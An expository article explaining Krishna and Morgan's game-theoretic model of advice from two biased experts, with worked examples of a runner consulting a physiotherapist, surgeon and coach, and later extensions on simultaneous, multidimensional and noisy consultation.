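# Krishna and Morgan's model of expertise: consulting two biased experts

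## Advice from one biased expert: the theory before 2001

Krishna and Morgan's model of expertise is a game-theoretic model of a decision maker who must act on advice from experts whose aims differ from hers. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan asked whether she learns more from two experts than from one. They found that a second expert does not help if he is biased in the same direction as the first, but does if he is biased in the opposite direction, unless both are extreme. When the biases are opposed, a further round in which the experts answer each other can reveal the whole truth. Krishna and Morgan built on two decades of work on strategic communication, which began with models of a single adviser.

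### Talk that costs nothing

Suppose a runner has hurt her knee and asks a physiotherapist how long to rest. The right answer depends on how bad the damage is, which he can judge and she cannot. They agree that a worse knee needs a longer rest, but the physiotherapist is cautious and, whatever the damage, wants her to rest one week longer than she would choose if she knew what he knows. He tells her something about the knee, and then she decides how long to rest.

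In the theory's terms, the runner is the decision maker and the physiotherapist is the expert. The state is the fact that determines her best choice (here, the condition of the knee), and the action is the length of rest she picks. The expert's bias, written b, is the difference between the action he prefers and the one she would prefer in the same state. It is positive if he wants more than she does and negative if he wants less. She knows his bias exactly, and the only thing she doesn't know is the state.

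The physiotherapist's advice is cheap talk, which means that it is free to give, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Economists had earlier studied costly signals, such as a degree that a weak student would find too hard to earn. A fall 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts such a degree with a job applicant simply telling the firm that he is a good worker. Every applicant would say this, so the firm learns nothing from it. The physiotherapist is in a better position than the applicant because he does not want the runner to rest for ever, so their interests partly coincide.

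Economists work out how much she can learn by finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a set of strategies and beliefs in which everyone acts optimally after every message, including unexpected ones, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule (the formula for revising probabilities given new information) wherever it applies. The rule does not apply to a message that the expert would never send in equilibrium. With one expert this gap matters little, because the runner can interpret any unexpected message as one of the usual ones, and the physiotherapist then gains nothing by sending it.

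One equilibrium always exists, called a babbling equilibrium, in which the advice conveys no information. If the runner ignores everything her physiotherapist says, he loses nothing by saying the same thing about every knee, and if he does that, she is right to ignore him.

### Why the expert cannot simply tell the truth

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what else is possible. Most later authors, including Krishna and Morgan, use the uniform-quadratic case of their model. The state t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision maker chooses an action y and suffers a loss of (y − t)², so her ideal action is t and large errors hurt her much more than small ones. The expert's loss is (y − t − b)², where b is his bias, so his ideal action is t + b. If the runner's best rest could be anything from 0 to 40 weeks, then 40 weeks corresponds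 to t = 1 and the physiotherapist's extra week is a bias of 1/40.

Full revelation, in which the decision maker takes her ideal action in every state, cannot be an equilibrium here. If the runner took the physiotherapist's reports at face value, he would say eleven weeks when her knee needed ten, because he wants her to rest for eleven. Subtracting a week from whatever he says would not solve the problem. Any code that let her work out the exact state would include a message that she reads as "eleven weeks", and he would send that message when the truth was ten. She would know this, so she would stop reading it that way.

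Vaguer messages can still be credible. If the physiotherapist can say only whether the damage is slight or serious, with an agreed dividing line between the two, he can still exaggerate, but not by a little. Calling a slight injury serious makes the runner rest much longer, and for most slight injuries that is longer than even the cautious physiotherapist would want.

The exact condition comes from the state that sits on the dividing line. Let one interval of states run from p to q and the next from q to r. A decision maker who minimises her expected squared error always chooses the average of the states she still thinks possible. On hearing the lower message she therefore takes the midpoint (p + q)/2, and on hearing the higher one she takes (q + r)/2. An expert who sees state q must be indifferent between these two actions. If he strictly preferred the higher one, so would an expert who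 saw a state slightly below q, and that expert would send the wrong message. His loss is symmetric around his ideal action q + b, so he is indifferent only if q + b lies halfway between the two midpoints:

q + b = ½ [(p + q)/2 + (q + r)/2]

Multiplying through by 4 and rearranging gives

r − q = (q − p) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the intervals were equal, an expert who saw a state on the border between two of them would send the higher message, because his bias makes him prefer an action closer to the higher one. Lengthening the upper interval moves its midpoint away from the action he prefers, until he no longer favors the higher message.

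Crawford and Sobel proved that under standard assumptions, not only in the uniform-quadratic case, every equilibrium is a partition equilibrium, in which the possible states are divided into intervals and the decision maker learns only which interval contains the true state. Babbling is the case with a single interval.

### How much one expert reveals

The expert's bias, b, limits the number of intervals. If the first interval has length d, the others have lengths d + 4b, d + 8b and so on. The N lengths must add up to 1, so Nd + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since d must be positive, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). Two intervals require a bias below 1/4, three require one below 1/12, and four require one below 1/24.

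An expert with a bias of 1/4 or more therefore reveals nothing alone. If the lower of two intervals is made as small as possible, the lower message leads to an action near 0 and the higher one to an action near 1/2. Even when the state is 0, an expert with a bias of 1/4 wants an action of 1/4, which is as close to 1/2 as it is to 0. There is no state in which he would reliably choose the lower message, so it conveys nothing. In the runner's case, this happens once the physiotherapist wants ten extra weeks.

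With his actual bias of 1/40, he can do much better. He can use at most four intervals, because five would require a bias strictly below 1/40. The intervals have lengths 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with breaks at 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10. In weeks, he tells the runner whether her knee needs less than 4, 4 to 12, 12 to 24, or more than 24, and she rests for 2, 8, 18 or 32. If her knee needs exactly 12 weeks, he would like her to rest for 13, which is halfway between 8 and 18.

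The interval lengths determine the decision maker's expected loss. Within an interval of length L her expected squared error is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval contributes L³/12. The contributions of the four intervals add up to 0.1/12, or about 0.0083. With no advice she would choose 1/2, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083, ten times as much. The less informative equilibria give expected losses between these two figures.

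| Number of intervals (b = 1/40) | Break points | Expected loss | Typical error in the 40-week example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 | 11.5 weeks |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.021 | 5.9 weeks |
| 3 | 0.233, 0.567 | 0.011 | 4.2 weeks |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0083 | 3.7 weeks |

(The typical error is the square root of the expected loss, converted into weeks.)

A physiotherapist who is biased by a single week thus leaves the runner with a typical error of nearly four weeks. The error comes mostly from the vagueness that his bias makes necessary. He does not get his way on average, because the runner allows for his bias and rests, on average, as long as her knees require.

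The vagueness is also uneven. The physiotherapist is precise when he recommends a short rest, against his own inclination, and vague when he recommends a long one. The top interval accounts for 64 per cent of the expected loss and the bottom one for 1 per cent. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2016) gives the general formula for the loss, 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss that arises because the intervals cannot be equal. At b = 1/40 the second term makes up three eighths of the total.

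The definition of equilibrium does not guarantee that the expert and the decision maker will play the four-interval equilibrium rather than babbling. The usual reason to expect it is that both would choose it beforehand. In the uniform-quadratic case, the expert's expected loss is always the decision maker's plus b², so they rank the equilibria the same way. Crawford and Sobel showed, under somewhat stronger assumptions than their partition result needed, that before the expert sees the state both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the decision maker does better in it as the two parties' preferences move closer together. This equilibrium is the natural benchmark for a second expert, who has to reduce the decision maker's expected loss below 0.0083, not merely below the 0.083 that results from babbling.

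The model also assumes that the adviser and the decision maker meet only once. A runner who sees the same physiotherapist for years might keep him honest by threatening never to listen to him again. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, examined this threat in a setting where the truth comes out after each decision. The threat can work in theory, but carrying it out would hurt both sides, so both would have reason to make up. When Kivinen and Kuzmics required that the parties never both prefer to abandon a punishment, no equilibrium gave the decision maker close to her best payoff. Repeated meetings still help, but the equilibria that remain are compromises in which, for instance, the adviser tells the truth and the decision maker gives him part of what he wants.

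### Evidence that anyone can check

All this would change if the physiotherapist had a scan of the knee. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik divides most of the theory of direct communication into two traditions. In the first, which follows Crawford and Sobel, experts can say anything. In the second, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie about it.

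Even with one expert, verifiable evidence can reveal much more than cheap talk. A physiotherapist who wants a runner to rest for a long time will show a scan of a badly damaged knee. If he shows nothing, the runner can infer that the damage is not of the worst kind. But he would also show a scan of the next worst kind, so the runner can rule that out too. The same reasoning applies to each milder injury in turn, and a sceptical runner who knows that the physiotherapist has a scan learns exactly how bad the knee is. The runner can't reason this way with cheap talk, because the physiotherapist can claim the worst whatever the knee is like.

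Milgrom and Roberts (1985) used this framework in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 1986, to test the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica draw from this work a simple condition for full revelation: in every state, some party wants that state known. For example, a coach who wants the runner back in training would produce the scans that the physiotherapist withholds.

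Even here, competition does not always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied parties who may each hold separate evidence and must pay to disclose it. Each discloses less when the other discloses more, and the decision maker can be worse off with two parties than with one, even when the two want opposite things.

### Two experts and no evidence

Early work on unverifiable advice from more than one expert came from the study of legislatures, where committees know more about a bill than the chamber that votes on it. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel published the leading model in 1989. As Battaglini and colleagues describe it, two committees know the state exactly and have equal and opposite biases. They propose bills simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other. Under an open rule, the legislature may then adopt any policy. Under a closed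 rule, it must choose between one committee's bill and a fixed status quo, and the other committee's proposal serves only as information.

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium for the open rule, the legislature's expected loss is 16b³/3, the same as if it learned the state exactly except when the state lies in one interval of length 4b. For b = 1/40 this is about 0.00008, a hundredth of the loss with one expert. The closed rule adds roughly 0.0005 to the loss, because the committee that proposes the bill can pull the result towards its own side. These large gains depend on which equilibrium one picks, since the game has several. Gilligan and Krehbiel concentrated on those with simple strategies.

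Austen-Smith (1993), in *Interested Experts and Policy Advice*, dropped the assumption that the experts know everything. In his model, an uninformed House refers a bill to two specialist committees, either jointly or one after the other. He compared both procedures with referral to a single committee. Because each committee is imperfectly informed, a second one can help simply by adding information, which makes it hard to tell how much of any gain comes from the rivalry between the experts.

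If both experts know the state exactly, the second has no facts to add, so consulting him can help only by changing what the first is willing to say and what the decision maker can infer. Gilligan and Krehbiel had isolated that effect, but only for experts with equal and opposite biases who speak simultaneously. No one had yet settled what happens when both experts are biased in the same direction, when their biases are unequal, or when the second expert hears the first before speaking.

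## The 2001 results: experts with the same bias and experts with opposite biases

Krishna and Morgan settled these cases in *A model of expertise* with a game in which both experts know the state exactly and speak in turn. Expert 1 sends a message that everyone hears, expert 2 replies, and the decision maker then chooses an action. Everyone knows both biases. The decision maker may interpret the messages however she likes, but she cannot commit in advance to a way of responding.

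A runner who needs at most 40 weeks of rest cannot credibly threaten to rest for a year if her advisers contradict each other. After a contradiction, she would have no reason to carry out the threat, because whatever she believed about her knee, the longest rest she could sensibly choose would be 40 weeks, which corresponds to an action of 1.

### Why two experts cannot reveal everything

Proposition 1 of the paper is that no perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this game is fully revealing, whatever the two biases are.

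Suppose the runner consults her physiotherapist, who wants her to rest a week longer than she needs to, and then a surgeon, who wants her to rest even longer. She could take the shorter of the two periods they recommend, so that neither could gain by exaggerating alone. But the surgeon hears the physiotherapist's recommendation before giving his own. If the physiotherapist says eleven weeks when the runner's knee needs ten, the surgeon also prefers eleven to ten, so he repeats the figure and she rests for eleven.

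A different argument shows that she cannot always learn the exact state when the experts have opposite biases. Suppose a coach replaces the surgeon and speaks first, and he wants her to rest a week less than she should. Suppose also that she always learns the exact state, and that her knee needs 39½ weeks. The coach could send the message he normally sends when it needs 39. To deter him, the physiotherapist must have a reply that leads her to rest for at least 39½ weeks, and no reply can lead her to rest for more than 40. But the physiotherapist would give the same reply when her knee needed only 39 weeks, because he would then want her to rest for 40, and anything from 39½ to 40 suits him better than 39. She would therefore rest too long, which contradicts the assumption that she always learns the exact state.

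If she could credibly rest for 41 weeks, the problem would disappear, because that threat would deter the coach and the physiotherapist would gain nothing by using it against a coach who had told the truth. Full revelation fails with opposite biases only because the range of sensible actions has a limit, and the argument applies only to states near that limit.

### Two experts who pull the same way

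*A model of expertise* uses a main example of two experts biased in the same direction, where expert 1 has a bias of 1/40 and expert 2 has a bias of 1/9. In the runner's case, the physiotherapist wants one extra week and the surgeon wants about four and a half. The table compares ways of consulting them.

| Who advises | Break points | Expected loss | Typical error in the 40-week example |
|---|---|---|---|
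| Expert 1 alone | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0083 | 3.7 weeks |
| Expert 2 alone | 0.278 | 0.0332 | 7.3 weeks |
| Both, if neither knows of the other | 0.1, 0.278, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0081 | 3.6 weeks |
| Both, in the best equilibrium where both matter | 0.014, 0.128, 0.342 | 0.0247 | 6.3 weeks |

If neither expert knew about the other, the decision maker could combine their two partitions and gain a little. Once the experts know about each other, this is no longer an equilibrium. In the best equilibrium where she uses both experts' messages, her loss is three times what it would have been with expert 1 alone.

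The joint equilibrium is worse than expert 1's advice alone because the highest break point moves down. When expert 1 advises alone, he separates the top two intervals at 0.6. In the joint equilibrium, expert 2 separates them, and he wants a high action so much that he would call a state of 0.5 "high". He is willing to distinguish the two intervals only if the upper one is longer by 4/9, which moves the break down to 0.342. Expert 1 still sets the two lower breaks, but he has a shorter range to divide, so they move down from 0.3 to 0.128 and from 0.1 to 0.014. The top interval, already the longest, grows from 0.4 to 0.66 and accounts for almost all of the loss.

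Expert 2 can deter expert 1 from misreporting, but when their biases are alike this does not help the decision maker. In another equilibrium of the same example, the lowest break is at 1/180. In states just above it, expert 1 prefers the lowest action, 1/360, to the one the equilibrium assigns, 23/360. He does not ask for the lowest action because expert 2 would then disagree and cause the third action, 83/360, which expert 1 likes least of the three. This threat keeps the break lower than it could be with expert 1 alone, and the loss rises slightly, to 0.0250.

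The general proof follows the same lines. Suppose that just below some break between a lower and a higher action, the less biased expert preferred the higher one. The more biased expert would prefer it too, so expert 1 could send the message for the higher interval, confident that expert 2 would not pull the action back down. To prevent this, each interval must be at least 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the smaller of the two biases. With the less biased expert alone, each interval is exactly 4b longer. Adding a second expert can therefore only leave the breaks where they were or move them down, and moving them down makes the long upper intervals longer.

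Proposition 2 shows that adding an expert who is at least as biased in the same direction never gives the decision maker more information than the less biased expert gives alone. This holds however close or far apart the two biases are. The decision maker can avoid any added loss from consulting both by ignoring the more biased expert, which is also an equilibrium. Before the state is known, even that expert would prefer to be ignored, because he ranks the equilibria as she does. In the January 1999 draft of *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan compared the effect to Gresham's law, with bad advice driving out good.

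The proposition covers only monotonic equilibria, in which the action never falls as the state rises. Every equilibrium with one expert is monotonic, but some equilibria with two experts are not. The 1999 draft gives an example with biases of 11/160 and 3/20, in which the action drops from 0.19 to 0.1475 when the state passes 0.28 and remains at 0.1475 until the state reaches 0.34. Between those two states everyone would prefer 0.19, but expert 1 doesn't suggest it because expert 2 would disagree, and the resulting action would be 0.67.

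The example shows that non-monotonic equilibria exist, but it doesn't show that they help, since its expected loss is about 0.027, compared with 0.022 for consulting expert 1 alone. Krishna and Morgan also proved that, in the uniform-quadratic case, every equilibrium is monotonic if the more biased of two like-minded experts speaks first. Restricting attention to monotonic equilibria can therefore exclude equilibria only when the less biased expert speaks first.

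### Two experts who pull in opposite ways

Now suppose the coach has a bias of −1/12 and the physiotherapist a bias of 1/12, so they want to move the runner's rest by three and a third weeks in opposite directions. If the runner consults only the physiotherapist, she can learn only whether the state is below or above 1/3, and her expected loss is 1/36, or about 0.028. If she consults only the coach, her expected loss is the same, but the break is at 2/3.

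Together they can support three intervals, with breaks at 2/9 and 7/9. The coach speaks first and tells her whether the state is above 7/9. If he says yes, she takes the action 8/9. If he says no, the physiotherapist tells her whether it is above 2/9, and she takes 1/2 if it is and 1/9 if it isn't. Each expert identifies the states at the end of the range he dislikes, so the coach, who wants a short rest, identifies the worst injuries.

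The expected loss falls to 0.016 because each expert shortens the range over which the other can exaggerate. The physiotherapist's vague upper message covers every state from 1/3 to 1 when he advises alone, but only those from 2/9 to 7/9 once the coach has ruled out the states above 7/9.

### A test for self-serving advice

The decision maker can do much better than this by making one expert check the other. In Krishna and Morgan's construction, she follows expert 2's correction unless it is self-serving, meaning that it would benefit him if expert 1 had told the truth. If it is self-serving, she follows expert 1.

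The physiotherapist's ideal action is 1/12 above the state. If the coach has honestly recommended m, the physiotherapist would like anything between m and m + 1/6 better than m itself. She therefore ignores corrections in that range and listens only to corrections of at least 1/6, or almost seven weeks, upwards. (She can also accept a correction downwards, since the physiotherapist would not want one if the coach were honest.)

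Suppose her knee needs 20 weeks and the coach says so. The physiotherapist wants 23⅓, but the smallest increase she will accept is to 26⅔, which is no better for him than 20. So he agrees with the coach, and she rests for 20 weeks.

Suppose instead that the coach says 18. The physiotherapist still wants 23⅓ weeks, and he can now get the runner to rest for 24⅔, which is much closer to his ideal than 18. He objects, and she follows his advice. The coach wanted 16⅔ weeks and would have got 20 by telling the truth, but by understating the injury he gets 24⅔. A larger lie would not help him, since the physiotherapist could then get exactly the 23⅓ weeks he wants. Overstating the injury would also leave the coach worse off, because the runner would rest for more than 20 weeks.

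The coach therefore tells the truth and the physiotherapist agrees with him. The disagreements that keep the coach honest never occur in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the runner should believe if one does occur. The equilibrium depends on her interpreting an unexpected objection in this particular way, which the definition of equilibrium does not require.

The test works only if the decision maker is willing to take the action m + 2b₂ after a recommendation of m, where b₂ is expert 2's bias. No belief could justify an action above 1, so the test can reveal every state exactly up to 1 − 2b₂, which is 5/6 here. For higher states, expert 1 says only that the state is above 5/6, and she takes the midpoint of that interval, 11/12. This equilibrium is semi-revealing, meaning that she learns the state exactly over part of its range and only roughly over the rest.

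The only loss comes from the top interval, which has length 2b₂. This loss is (2b₂)³/12, or 2b₂³/3, which is about 0.0004 when b₂ is 1/12. The typical error falls from 6.7 weeks with one expert to 0.8 weeks with both. For the same biases, Gilligan and Krehbiel's open-rule equilibrium has an unrevealed interval twice as long, so its loss is eight times as large.

### How biased the first expert may be

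If expert 1's bias is less than half the size of expert 2's, he has a reason to lie in the highest states. Krishna and Morgan wrote that the exact size of expert 1's bias plays no role in this construction, which is true for the coach in the example but not for every expert.

Suppose expert 1's bias is only −1/48 and the state is 1. He wants an action of 47/48, but the described strategies give him 11/12, or 44/48. If he instead recommends a very low action, expert 2 will object and obtain an action of 1, which expert 1 prefers to 44/48. He would do this in every state above 47/48, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

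The flaw is easily fixed if expert 1 divides the top interval himself, much as a single expert divides the whole range. He can do this credibly because his bias is so small. In this example he can distinguish states between 5/6 and 23/24 from those above 23/24. The top action is then 47/48, exactly what he wants in state 1, so he no longer gains by provoking a correction. The decision maker also learns more than in the original construction, and her loss falls from 0.0004 to 0.00017. The same repair works for any smaller bias if expert 1 divides the top interval as finely as he credibly can.

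The main result, Proposition 3, therefore stands. If one expert is a moderate, adding another with the opposite bias, however large, always gives the decision maker more information than the moderate gives alone. In the proof, when an expert with bias b₂ advises alone, his highest break always lies below 1 − 2b₂. The semi-revealing equilibrium reveals every state up to that point exactly, so the decision maker learns everything she would have learned from him alone, and more. Both experts also gain.

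### When the state has no upper limit

The remaining loss comes from the end of the range, so removing that end should remove the loss. Krishna and Morgan mentioned this case in a footnote, and Miura (2012) set it out in *Strategic Communication Games*. If the state can be any number, however large or small, and the experts have opposing biases, the test for self-serving advice leads them to reveal the whole truth.

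The result depends on the state and the action each having only one dimension. Miura (2014) showed in *Multidimensional cheap talk with sequential messages* that the test generally fails when they have two. His dissertation gives the example of experts advising on alcohol taxes. If they discuss only the total tax and disagree about it, they have no room for a deal. If they discuss whiskey and wine separately, they may both prefer a low tax on wine and a high one on whiskey to the best policy for society. The first expert can then propose that combination, and the second will support it.

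Miura devised a stricter test that also rejects objections in a direction that could benefit the first expert. If the state can take any value, this test restores full revelation whenever the two biases point at least a right angle apart. If the angle is smaller, no way of interpreting the messages achieves full revelation. The stricter test still works if the second expert occasionally knows nothing about the state, but it fails if both experts observe the state with small independent errors, because honest experts will then disagree.

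### Extremists and the order of speaking

In the abstract of the published *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan say that consulting two experts with opposite biases is always beneficial, but there is an exception when both are extremists. An expert who wants high actions is an extremist if, in every state, he likes an action of 1 at least as well as the decision maker's ideal action. In the uniform-quadratic case this means a bias of 1/2 or more, since in state 0 he must like an action of 1 at least as well as an action of 0. The physiotherapist would have to want at least 20 extra weeks to be an extremist.

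Even a moderate expert with a bias of 1/3 reveals nothing by himself, because his bias exceeds 1/4. But if he speaks after an expert with a sufficiently large opposite bias, such as −1/3, the decision maker learns the state exactly whenever it is at most 1/3. Her expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.025.

Two opposed extremists convey nothing in any monotonic equilibrium (Proposition 4). This result is called the "crossfire effect" in the 1999 draft, after *Crossfire*, an American television programme that set political opponents against each other. To pass the test for self-serving advice, an extremist's upward correction would have to exceed expert 1's recommendation by at least 1. The whole range has a length of only 1, so there is no room for such a correction. A partition fails too. Without a usable correction, at least one expert must be indifferent at each break, so the intervals on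 either side must differ in length by 4b. For an extremist, 4b is at least 2, which is longer than the whole range.

When an extremist is paired with a moderate, the result depends on who speaks last. Suppose the coach has a bias of −1/2 and the physiotherapist a bias of 1/3. If the coach speaks first, the physiotherapist can correct him, and the runner learns every state up to 1/3. If the physiotherapist speaks first, the coach's corrections would have to be at least 1 below the physiotherapist's recommendation to pass the test, and no belief could justify an action below 0. Neither expert would convey any information if consulted alone, so the only monotonic equilibrium is babbling, and the runner's loss is again 0.083.

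With two moderates, the order in which they speak affects how much the decision maker gains. The loss in the semi-revealing equilibrium depends on the cube of the last speaker's bias. If the biases are 1/8 and −1/4, the loss is about 0.0013 when the less biased expert speaks last and 0.0104 when the more biased one does. The decision maker should therefore hear the more biased expert first and let the less biased one check him. Krishna and Morgan expected the construction to carry over to larger panels as long as the least biased expert does not speak first, but they left open whether a larger panel could reveal more information than two experts.

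## Rebuttal, other ways of consulting, and laboratory tests

With opposing biases, what the runner fails to learn depends on who speaks last. If the physiotherapist does, there is too little room for his corrections near 40 weeks, and she learns only roughly how severe the worst injuries are. If the coach does, the same happens with the mildest ones. Krishna and Morgan's last construction uses both orders in a single conversation. The abstract of the January 1999 draft of *A model of expertise* does not mention this idea, but the published abstract presents it as a way to achieve full revelation.

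### A second turn for the first expert

Suppose the coach and the physiotherapist again have biases of −1/12 and 1/12, or 3⅓ weeks each way, and everyone agrees on a dividing line of 20 weeks. The coach speaks first. If the knee needs less than 20 weeks, he reports the exact figure, and the physiotherapist may correct it upwards, but only by 6⅔ weeks or more, as in the test for self-serving advice. If the knee needs 20 weeks or more, the coach passes and the physiotherapist reports the figure. The coach may then correct it downwards, again only by 6⅔ weeks or more.

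Full revelation was impossible in a single round when the knee needed 39½ weeks. With rebuttal, the coach passes and the physiotherapist says 39½. The coach would like 36⅙, but the smallest correction he can make leads to 32⅚, which is no closer to what he wants, so he leaves the figure alone. If the physiotherapist said 40 instead, the coach could bring the runner down to 33⅓, and the physiotherapist would regret having exaggerated.

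The coach cannot gain by passing when he should report. Suppose he passes although the knee needs only 10 weeks. The physiotherapist can then name any figure below the dividing line, and the runner will follow it without hearing from the coach again. The physiotherapist would choose 13⅓ weeks, which the coach likes less than 10. This option does no harm when the true figure is above the line, because the physiotherapist does not want to shorten the rest. The coach also cannot gain by naming a low figure when he should pass, because the physiotherapist would correct it and the runner would rest at least as long as she should.

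The dividing line has to leave room for both kinds of correction. It can be no higher than 1 − 2b₂, where the physiotherapist's corrections run out, and no lower than 2|b₁|, where the coach's do. Such a line exists if

|b₁| + |b₂| ≤ ½,

which is the condition in Proposition 5. In the example the biases sum to 1/6, so any line between 6⅔ and 33⅓ weeks will do. With biases of −1/3 and 1/3 they sum to 2/3, and the construction fails: the physiotherapist's corrections work only up to 13⅓ weeks and the coach's only from 26⅔.

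Only the coach speaks twice. His second turn helps little when the biases are small, since the typical error in the example was already only 0.8 weeks. With biases of −1/4 and 1/4, the largest the condition allows when the two are equal in size, his second turn removes a typical error of about four weeks.

### Why more rounds do not help like-minded experts

By Proposition 6, no number of further rounds produces full revelation if both experts are biased in the same direction. The reason is clearest near the top of the range. Suppose the runner consults the physiotherapist and the surgeon, who both want her to rest too long, and her knee needs 39½ weeks. Both experts prefer 40 weeks to any other rest she could sensibly choose.

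If she always learned the truth, some sequence of messages would lead her to rest for 40 weeks when she needed 40. The experts can send the same sequence when she needs only 39½. The last speaker will complete it because it gives him his favorite outcome. The previous speaker knows this and so sends his message in the sequence too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first message. She therefore rests for 40 weeks in both cases and doesn't learn exactly how long she needs. A coach would have sent a different message, but neither of these experts has any reason to.

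### Asking both at the same time

The argument fails if neither expert hears the other. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) point out in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* that Krishna and Morgan published results for both cases in 2001. Krishna and Morgan's separate article on legislative rules has a fully revealing equilibrium with simultaneous messages, whereas *A Model of Expertise* rules one out when the experts speak in turn.

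Taking the shorter of two recommendations did not help the runner when the surgeon could hear the physiotherapist's figure and repeat it. If the experts report simultaneously and both want high actions, the same rule is enough to get the truth from them. If the knee needs ten weeks and the surgeon says ten, the physiotherapist, who wants a longer rest, cannot lengthen it by saying eleven and would shorten it by saying nine. The surgeon is in the same position, so both tell the truth.

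The rule also fails if the experts make small errors of judgment. If each expert makes his own slight error in assessing the knee, each will give the lower report about half the time. A physiotherapist who adds a day to his honest figure lengthens the rest when his report is the lower one and changes nothing otherwise. The surgeon reasons the same way, so both exaggerate.

Even without errors, truth-telling is fragile under this rule. If the knee needs ten weeks, saying eleven never leaves the physiotherapist worse off than saying ten, and it leaves him better off if the surgeon exaggerates too. He tells the truth only if he is certain that the surgeon will tell the truth too.

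### Changing the assumptions

Much of the later theory concerns how far full revelation depends on the 2001 model's assumptions. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) let the decision cover several issues and had the experts send their messages simultaneously. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) illustrates his construction with an example that is easily adapted to the runner. Suppose she must also decide how many strength sessions to do each week. The physiotherapist wants too much rest but is impartial about the sessions, and the coach wants too many sessions but is impartial about the rest. She follows the coach on rest and the physiotherapist on sessions. Neither influences the issue on which he is biased, so both may as well be honest, however large their biases.

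The construction still works if both experts are biased on both issues. Suppose the coach wants one week less rest and one more session, and the physiotherapist wants one more of each. The coach's biases cancel out in the sum of weeks and sessions, and the physiotherapist's cancel out in the difference. The runner can therefore work out both numbers from the sum of the coach's recommendations and the difference between the physiotherapist's. This generally works as long as the experts' biases do not lie along the same line.

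Battaglini also asked what the decision maker should believe when two reports on a single issue contradict each other. He supposed that each expert is on rare occasions mistaken, independently of the other. A runner who hears ten weeks from one and fourteen from the other should then conclude that one of them has erred, but a report's being lower is no evidence that it is correct. To follow the rule "believe the lower report", she must assume that the mistake is always in the higher one. If she instead gives some weight to each, an expert can move her by exaggerating slightly. Battaglini showed that on a single dimension, when the biases are large enough, full revelation is impossible if her beliefs must allow for a mistake in either report.

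With several issues and no limits on the state, every pair of messages in his construction points to a possible state, so the difficulty never arises. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) restored the limits. If the runner can rest for at most 40 weeks, a sum from one expert and a difference from the other may together imply 42. She then knows that someone has lied but not who, and must choose an action that rewards neither expert. Ambrus and Takahashi found that full revelation is impossible if the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions. The end of the range was also the obstacle in the 2001 model, so adding issues alone does not remove it.

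Ming Li (2010) assumed that the experts' biases are private. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) reports that he compared simultaneous, sequential and hierarchical consultation and found that competition helps the decision maker and that simultaneous advice is best for her. It also describes a 2016 model by Quement with unknown biases, in which the experts speak in turn and adding experts makes the decision maker worse off.

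The test for self-serving advice relies on the runner's knowledge of the experts' biases. She demands corrections of at least 6⅔ weeks because that is twice the physiotherapist's bias. If she overestimates his bias by a week, she will demand 8⅔ weeks. The coach can then understate her needs by almost a week, because the physiotherapist would rather accept this than make so large a correction. If she underestimates his bias by a week, she will demand only 4⅔ weeks, and the physiotherapist would "correct" even an honest report. To prevent this, the coach overstates her needs by a week. Provided that both experts know of her mistake, a one-week error about the bias leads to a one-week error in her rest. The test therefore degrades gradually, at least when her error is small compared with the experts' biases.

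Ambrus and Lu (2014) gave the experts slightly noisy information. As Atakan and colleagues summarize the result, equilibria can still come arbitrarily close to full revelation if the range of states is large enough. The method divides the range into many short intervals and gives each a two-part code. One expert reports the first part and the other reports the second. Intervals that share one part of their code lie far apart, so a false report would move the action much further than either expert wants. Every combination of reports also identifies an interval, so the reports can't contradict each other. The range must be large enough to keep intervals with a shared part far apart.

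Atakan and colleagues let two experts with the same preferences choose what to find out before they report. In equilibrium both choose to learn the same thing, so a lie by either one contradicts the other's report. The decision maker cannot tell who lied, but she can respond with an action that both dislike whatever they have learned. The physiotherapist and the surgeon, for example, would both be dismayed if she went straight back to running. With quadratic losses, experts who don't yet know the state rank information as she does, so they choose to learn the state exactly, and she learns it from their reports. This is the opposite of the 2001 result for like biases, and it depends on neither expert hearing the other's report.

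Private consultation has its own weakness, because experts who can talk beforehand may agree on the same exaggeration, even if they cannot bind themselves to it. Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, examined this problem for a decision maker with only two possible actions and experts who lose more the further they depart from the truth. Among simple ways of consulting, only hearing experts with opposed interests publicly and in turn led to correct decisions without wasteful lying and also withstood such collusion. The first expert's report determines how strong a claim the second must make to change the decision. The decision maker sets this requirement so high that the second expert would not gain by meeting it with a lie.

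Vaccari's result agrees with Krishna and Morgan about whom to consult and in what order, but rebuttal is unnecessary in his model because lying is costly. He notes that no procedure is efficient in this setting if lying is free. With only two actions, the decision maker cannot demand a more distant correction from the second expert.

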